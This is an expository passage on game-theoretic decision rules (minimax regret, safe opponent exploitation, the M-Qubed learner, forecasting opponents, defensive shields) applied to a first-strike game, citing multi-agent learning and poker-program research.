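| A's action | Regret if B waits | Regret if B strikes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Strike | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, A therefore waits. Unlike maxmin, this rule counts the 4 points A would lose by attacking a peaceful counterpart, and A still needs to know only its own payoffs. When each side has two actions, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that B is equally likely to wait or strike.

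Assuming even odds of an attack is pessimistic when the stakes are high. If a surprise attack would leave A with −40 instead of 0, waiting has a largest regret of 42 and striking still has 4, so A strikes to minimize its largest regret. A makes the same choice whenever the victim's payoff is below −2, however unlikely an attack is.

An agent that minimises its worst-case regret and can randomise will sometimes strike, even in the original game. If it strikes with probability q, its regret is 4q when B waits and 2(1 − q) when B strikes. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/3, so the agent attacks a peaceful counterpart one time in three. Two such agents both wait in four games out of nine and average 6 points each.

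An option that the agent would never use can also change its choice. Suppose A can put up a shield that pays 5 if B strikes but −20 if B waits. The largest regret from waiting is now 5, because the shield would have paid 5 against an attack. The largest regret from striking is still 4, and the largest from using the shield is 30. A therefore strikes to minimize its largest regret, though it would have waited if the shield had not been available.

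Regret also takes B's behavior as given. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object to a related standard for learning programs, which requires a program to do at least as well as the best fixed reply to its opponent's moves so far. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, against an opponent that copies the program's last move, only constant defection meets this standard, although cooperating would score higher.

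### A cap on possible losses

The designer of a poker program has to decide how far it should rely on a forecast of an opponent's play. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first measured how a program performs when it relies on its forecast completely. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, and computed the strategy that would win most from each one. They then played all seven counter-strategies against every program. The one built to beat a weak program called A80 won 1.048 small bets a hand from it, more than the 0.75 that a player loses by always folding, but it lost to every other program.

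Johanson and colleagues' alternative is the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent will follow the forecast with probability p and otherwise do whatever suits it best, then solves that modified game for an equilibrium. The player trusts the forecast completely when p is 1 and ignores it when p is 0. They prove that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same worst-case loss does better against the forecast. They chose p so that the worst case was a loss of about 100 units a hand. The counter-strategy for A80 then won only 293 units a hand against A80, but lost no more than 29 to any of the others.

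In poker, the opponent's best move is also the one that hurts the player most. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) covers games where the two can differ. Its agent assumes that the opponent will either play as predicted or choose its own best reply to the agent's strategy. The agent also limits its risk by using only strategies whose expected payoff is never more than r below its security value, the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does.

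In the first-strike game, B's best reply to waiting is to wait, so A would like to wait. But if A waits and B strikes, A gets 0, which is below its security value of 2. If A can risk falling at most r below its security value, and r is less than 2, it has to strike with a probability of at least 1 − r/2.

| Loss A will risk (r) | Chance that A strikes | A's payoff if B waits | A's payoff if B strikes |
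|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | 10 | 0 |

An agent that will risk at most one point attacks half of its peaceful counterparts. If a surprise attack left it with −40, the same limit would make it attack 98 per cent of them. Caution in poker reduces the cautious player's own winnings, but here it harms the other side.

The cap can grow with experience. Damer and Gini describe a method by McCracken and Bowling in which the cap rises by 1/n in round n, plus whatever the agent's strategy earned above its security value in the previous round, or minus any shortfall. Suppose A expects B to wait. The cap starts at 1, so A strikes with probability one half. If B waits, that strategy has earned 8 on average, the cap rises to 7.5, and A waits from the second round on. If B strikes every time, A loses only about 5 points in 100 rounds, even if it keeps expecting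 B to wait.

When A risks a payoff of −40, it needs an allowance of 42 before it can wait every time. It would strike a peaceful B about four times in the first eight rounds, and few counterparts would stay peaceful after being struck that often.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation method (2015) has a similar difficulty. According to Damer and Gini, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy by default, and when an opponent's mistakes have given it extra winnings, it risks up to that amount on exploiting the opponent. A version for the first-strike game with the security strategy as its default would begin by striking. If B were waiting, A would get 6, which is 4 above its security value and enough to cover the risk of two rounds of waiting. But A would have gained those 4 points by attacking a peaceful counterpart, which might then stop waiting.

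Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation algorithms have succeeded in small zero-sum games, where the equilibrium is usually known in advance, but do not scale to games like no-limit poker. In large games, a program can't compute an exact equilibrium, so it has weaknesses even if it doesn't try to exploit anyone. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore sets a weaker requirement, that adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy more exploitable. Under that standard, the starting strategy matters a great deal, because an agent that already waits may go on waiting, while one that starts out striking may not stop.

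### Safe against enemies, at peace with copies

Powers and Shoham set three requirements for a program that plays the same game many times:

- against a chosen class of opponents, its average payoff should approach the best possible;
- against any opponent, it should average at least its security value;
- against a copy of itself, it should do at least as well as in the worst equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

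The last of these, which they call compatibility, rules out the maxmin agent. In the first-strike game, peace is better for both sides than either of the other equilibria, so two copies of a compatible agent must average close to 10, but two maxmin agents average 2.

The requirements can coexist because they apply to averages over many rounds. Powers and Shoham's program starts by waiting, which here would give it the highest payoff if the opponent gave its best reply. After a trial period it chooses its next strategy based on the opponent's record, and it reverts to the maxmin strategy for a while whenever its average drops too far below the security value. Suppose B always strikes, and A waits for 100 rounds before it gives up. Over 10,000 rounds A averages 1.98, almost its security value. If A's payoff for waiting while B strikes were −40, it would need 210,000 rounds to reach the same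 average.

Powers and Shoham tested the program in a large set of games against ten other strategies and itself, with 200,000 rounds per match. It earned more than any other strategy did against every opponent except its own copy. A strategy that keeps using the program's opening play throughout earned more against that copy, because the program always gives way to it in games like Chicken. Among strategies paired with themselves, the program came a close second.

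Their program has to know the other side's payoffs. M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, describe, sees only its own payoffs and everyone's actions. It balances three tendencies:

1. It learns the long-run value of each action after each recent pattern of play, and usually picks the best.
2. It starts by assuming that every action has the highest possible value, so it keeps trying risky cooperation until experience has lowered the estimate.
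3. It tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below the security value. The chance that it plays cautiously is (loss ÷ tolerance)¹⁰, where the designer sets the tolerance. At half the tolerance the chance is about 0.1 per cent, and at nine-tenths it is 35 per cent.

If M-Qubed's loss ever reaches the tolerance, it plays its maxmin strategy from then on. This limits its expected total loss, and over a long enough game its average payoff is at least its security value.

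Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed against 16 other learning programs in twelve games, with 300,000 rounds per match. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next program had 0.600. One of the games was a stag hunt in which hunting together pays 1, deserting a partner 0.75, mutual desertion 0.5 and being deserted 0. The payoffs have the same order as those of the first-strike game, but the equivalent of the strike threshold is only 1/3, so trust is harder to justify. Pairs of M-Qubed agents still learned to hunt together, while the four other programs tested in self-play mostly settled for the safe action. Removing M-Qubed's optimistic starting values reduced cooperation between copies more than any other change did.

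M-Qubed also played rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that knew its exact probabilities. It lost almost every round at first, and its average payoff took about 3,500 rounds to climb back to the security value. A version without the cautious tendency kept losing to the end.

In the first-strike game, M-Qubed's caution could lead it to strike everyone permanently if bad luck or unfortunate experiments early on used up its tolerance, as in the hot stove effect. A higher tolerance makes this less likely but gives a real enemy more time to exploit M-Qubed. In randomly generated games where one side's gain was the other's loss, M-Qubed did well at first, but small losses to its strongest rivals caused it to die out over 1,000 simulated generations.

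### Forecasting the other side's choices

Another approach assumes a plausible opponent instead of the most harmful one. Damer and Gini model an opponent that usually chooses the action with the highest payoff but sometimes errs, with the chance of each action proportional to e^(λ × its payoff). The opponent errs less often when λ is higher, and the agent estimates λ from past choices. If A waits, a benign B gets 10 from waiting and 6 from striking, so it strikes with probability 1/(1 + e^(4λ)). This probability is 50 per cent at λ = 0, 12 per cent at 0.5 and 2 per cent at 1.

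At the original stakes, A should wait when facing any such B, because even one that acts at random strikes less often than the threshold of 2/3. With −40 at stake, A should wait only if λ is above about 0.59. These results depend on knowing B's payoffs. If B would get 11 from striking a waiting A, it strikes 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1, and a more consistent B strikes even more often.

A Bayesian planner assigns probabilities to several kinds of counterpart. Suppose A thinks that 5 per cent of counterparts are predators and that a tenth of the benign ones are frightened enough to strike. The chance of attack is 14.5 per cent, low enough for A to wait at the original stakes. If a surprise attack left A with a payoff of −40, waiting would be worth 2.75 and striking 5.42, so A would strike even without a worst-case assumption. To estimate how frightened benign counterparts are, A also needs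 a model of what they think about A. Rios Insua and colleagues warn that modelling beliefs about beliefs can lead to an infinite hierarchy of decision problems.

*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) uses a rule for governments that have an estimate of the danger but little confidence in it. The government sets a floor for its expected payoff and chooses the option that still meets the floor under the largest error in the estimate. Suppose A's best estimate of the chance of attack is 5 per cent and its floor is 5. Waiting meets the floor as long as the true chance is at most 50 per cent, and striking only up to 25 per cent, so A waits. If the floor is 3, waiting meets it up to 70 per cent and striking up to 75 per cent, so A strikes. The higher floor favours waiting because only peace can provide a high payoff.

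They apply their model to defence budgets. Unlike most robust planners, the model lets the chance of attack depend on what the country spends, but it assumes that every kind of defence spending lowers that chance. It therefore leaves out the case in which A's weapons frighten B into attacking. A planner that followed it would have no reason to consider how its purchases look to B.

### Better options instead of better rules

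All these rules choose between waiting and striking, but a designer can also change the agent's options. When A could withdraw for a guaranteed payoff of 3, the maxmin agent withdrew, but an agent that weighed probabilities still struck if it put the chance of attack between 2/3 and 3/4.

To stop every agent of that second type from striking, the harmless fallback must be worth at least 3.33, the value of both waiting and striking at the strike threshold. With −40 at stake, it must be worth at least 5.65. A maxmin agent needs only a little more than 2 in either case, so a fallback that stops it from striking may not stop every agent of the second type.

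A defence that preserves most of the benefits of peace works better than a retreat. Suppose A can wait behind a shield that takes 1 point off its payoff, so that A gets 9 if B waits and 2.5 if B strikes. If A strikes instead, it gets 6 if B waits and 2 if B strikes. The shield is better in both cases, so A has no reason to strike, whatever it believes about B and whether it maximises its expected payoff, its worst payoff or anything in between. A also doesn't need to know B's payoffs.

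The shield should also protect A only while A waits, because armour that helps an attacker gives B a reason to strike first. Similarly, secure retaliatory forces reassure the other side only if they can't destroy its retaliatory forces. B also has to be able to tell a shield from a weapon. Finally, the shield must hold up in the worst case that A considers. If A is a maxmin agent and thinks B might be able to disable the shield, its worst-case payoffs are again 0 for waiting and 2 for striking, so it strikes.

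Agents can also overuse a harmless fallback. Two agents that always withdraw get 3 each, never meet, and never learn that they could have had 10. In some settings no action is harmless to everyone, as when a car brakes for a false alarm and the driver behind runs into it.

Designers can also make irreversible actions harder to take. In Schelling's warning-system model, two governments that each have a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm avoid war 81 per cent of the time. If each needed warnings from two independent sensors before launching, its chance of a false alarm would fall to 1 per cent, and the two governments would avoid war 98 per cent of the time. However, they would also respond to fewer real attacks. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks, both will detect the same attack only 81 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if the same flock of birds sets off both sensors.

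An agent risks less by testing a newcomer when the stakes are low. In the newcomer game, an agent that was 90 per cent sure of hostility, and would end up with −40 if attacked, needed more than 81 newcomers to make one test worthwhile. If it could first meet a newcomer at a tenth of the usual stakes, it would lose 4.5 points to a hostile reply instead of 45. The test would then be worthwhile with more than eight newcomers still to come.

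### When one mistake is final

Defenders of worst-case planning have a strong objection to most of these remedies. If B can destroy A with one blow and hide its aims until then, a hostile B can fake whatever evidence a rule requires before A relaxes, such as a run of peaceful rounds, an estimate of B's payoffs or a successful test.

Experiments support the reply. One of Damer and Gini's test opponents observed their agent for 50 rounds, then began to exploit what it had learned. By then the agent had built up a large allowance for risk and was nearly certain that its opponent was not responding to it, so it adjusted slowly. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* describes existing methods as often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. Weis and colleagues' adaptive agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they also learned to accept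 extortion.

Opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information, according to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025). *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends a poker program so that it can reason about earlier hands and depart from equilibrium to exploit poor play. An agent whose trust grows by a fixed formula would presumably be a good target for such a program.

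Low-stakes tests have the same weakness. Suppose a predator gets 11 from striking a waiting A and 10 from peace. At a tenth of the stakes, it gives up only 0.1 by behaving well, and it can still strike later for the full amount. If A survives and hits back in every later round, the predator gains 1 once and then loses 8 a round, so even a modest chance of one more round deters it. If A doesn't survive, nothing deters the predator, and the guarantees of M-Qubed and of Powers and Shoham's program also lapse, because they are about long-run averages and A has no later rounds.

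The objection does not apply to a shield that beats striking in both cases, since a worst-case planner would choose it too. Caps on losses meet the objection only if A can withstand losing the whole amount, and in the first-strike game a small enough cap means frequent attacks. Double warnings protect B from A's mistakes, but they help A only if B is benign and knows about them. Minimax regret and the forecasting methods do not meet the objection, because they either lead A to strike at these stakes or rely on an estimate that B can manipulate.

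Even when A has no shield, the objection doesn't show that A should strike, because it assumes that A's rule doesn't affect the chance of attack. B may know the rule and respond to it. If an attack would leave A with −40 and B's conduct is fixed, A should strike when the chance of attack is above 8.7 per cent. But if B knows that A always strikes, a benign B strikes as well, and A gets 2. Waiting openly is worth 10 − 50p, where p is the chance that B is a predator. That is better than 2 as long as p is below 16 per cent, nearly twice the threshold when B's conduct is fixed.

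But if a surprise attack would leave A with −1,000, the limit is about 0.8 per cent even after allowing for reputation. Nobody can estimate a concealed risk that precisely, so with stakes this high a better shield would help A more than a better decision rule.
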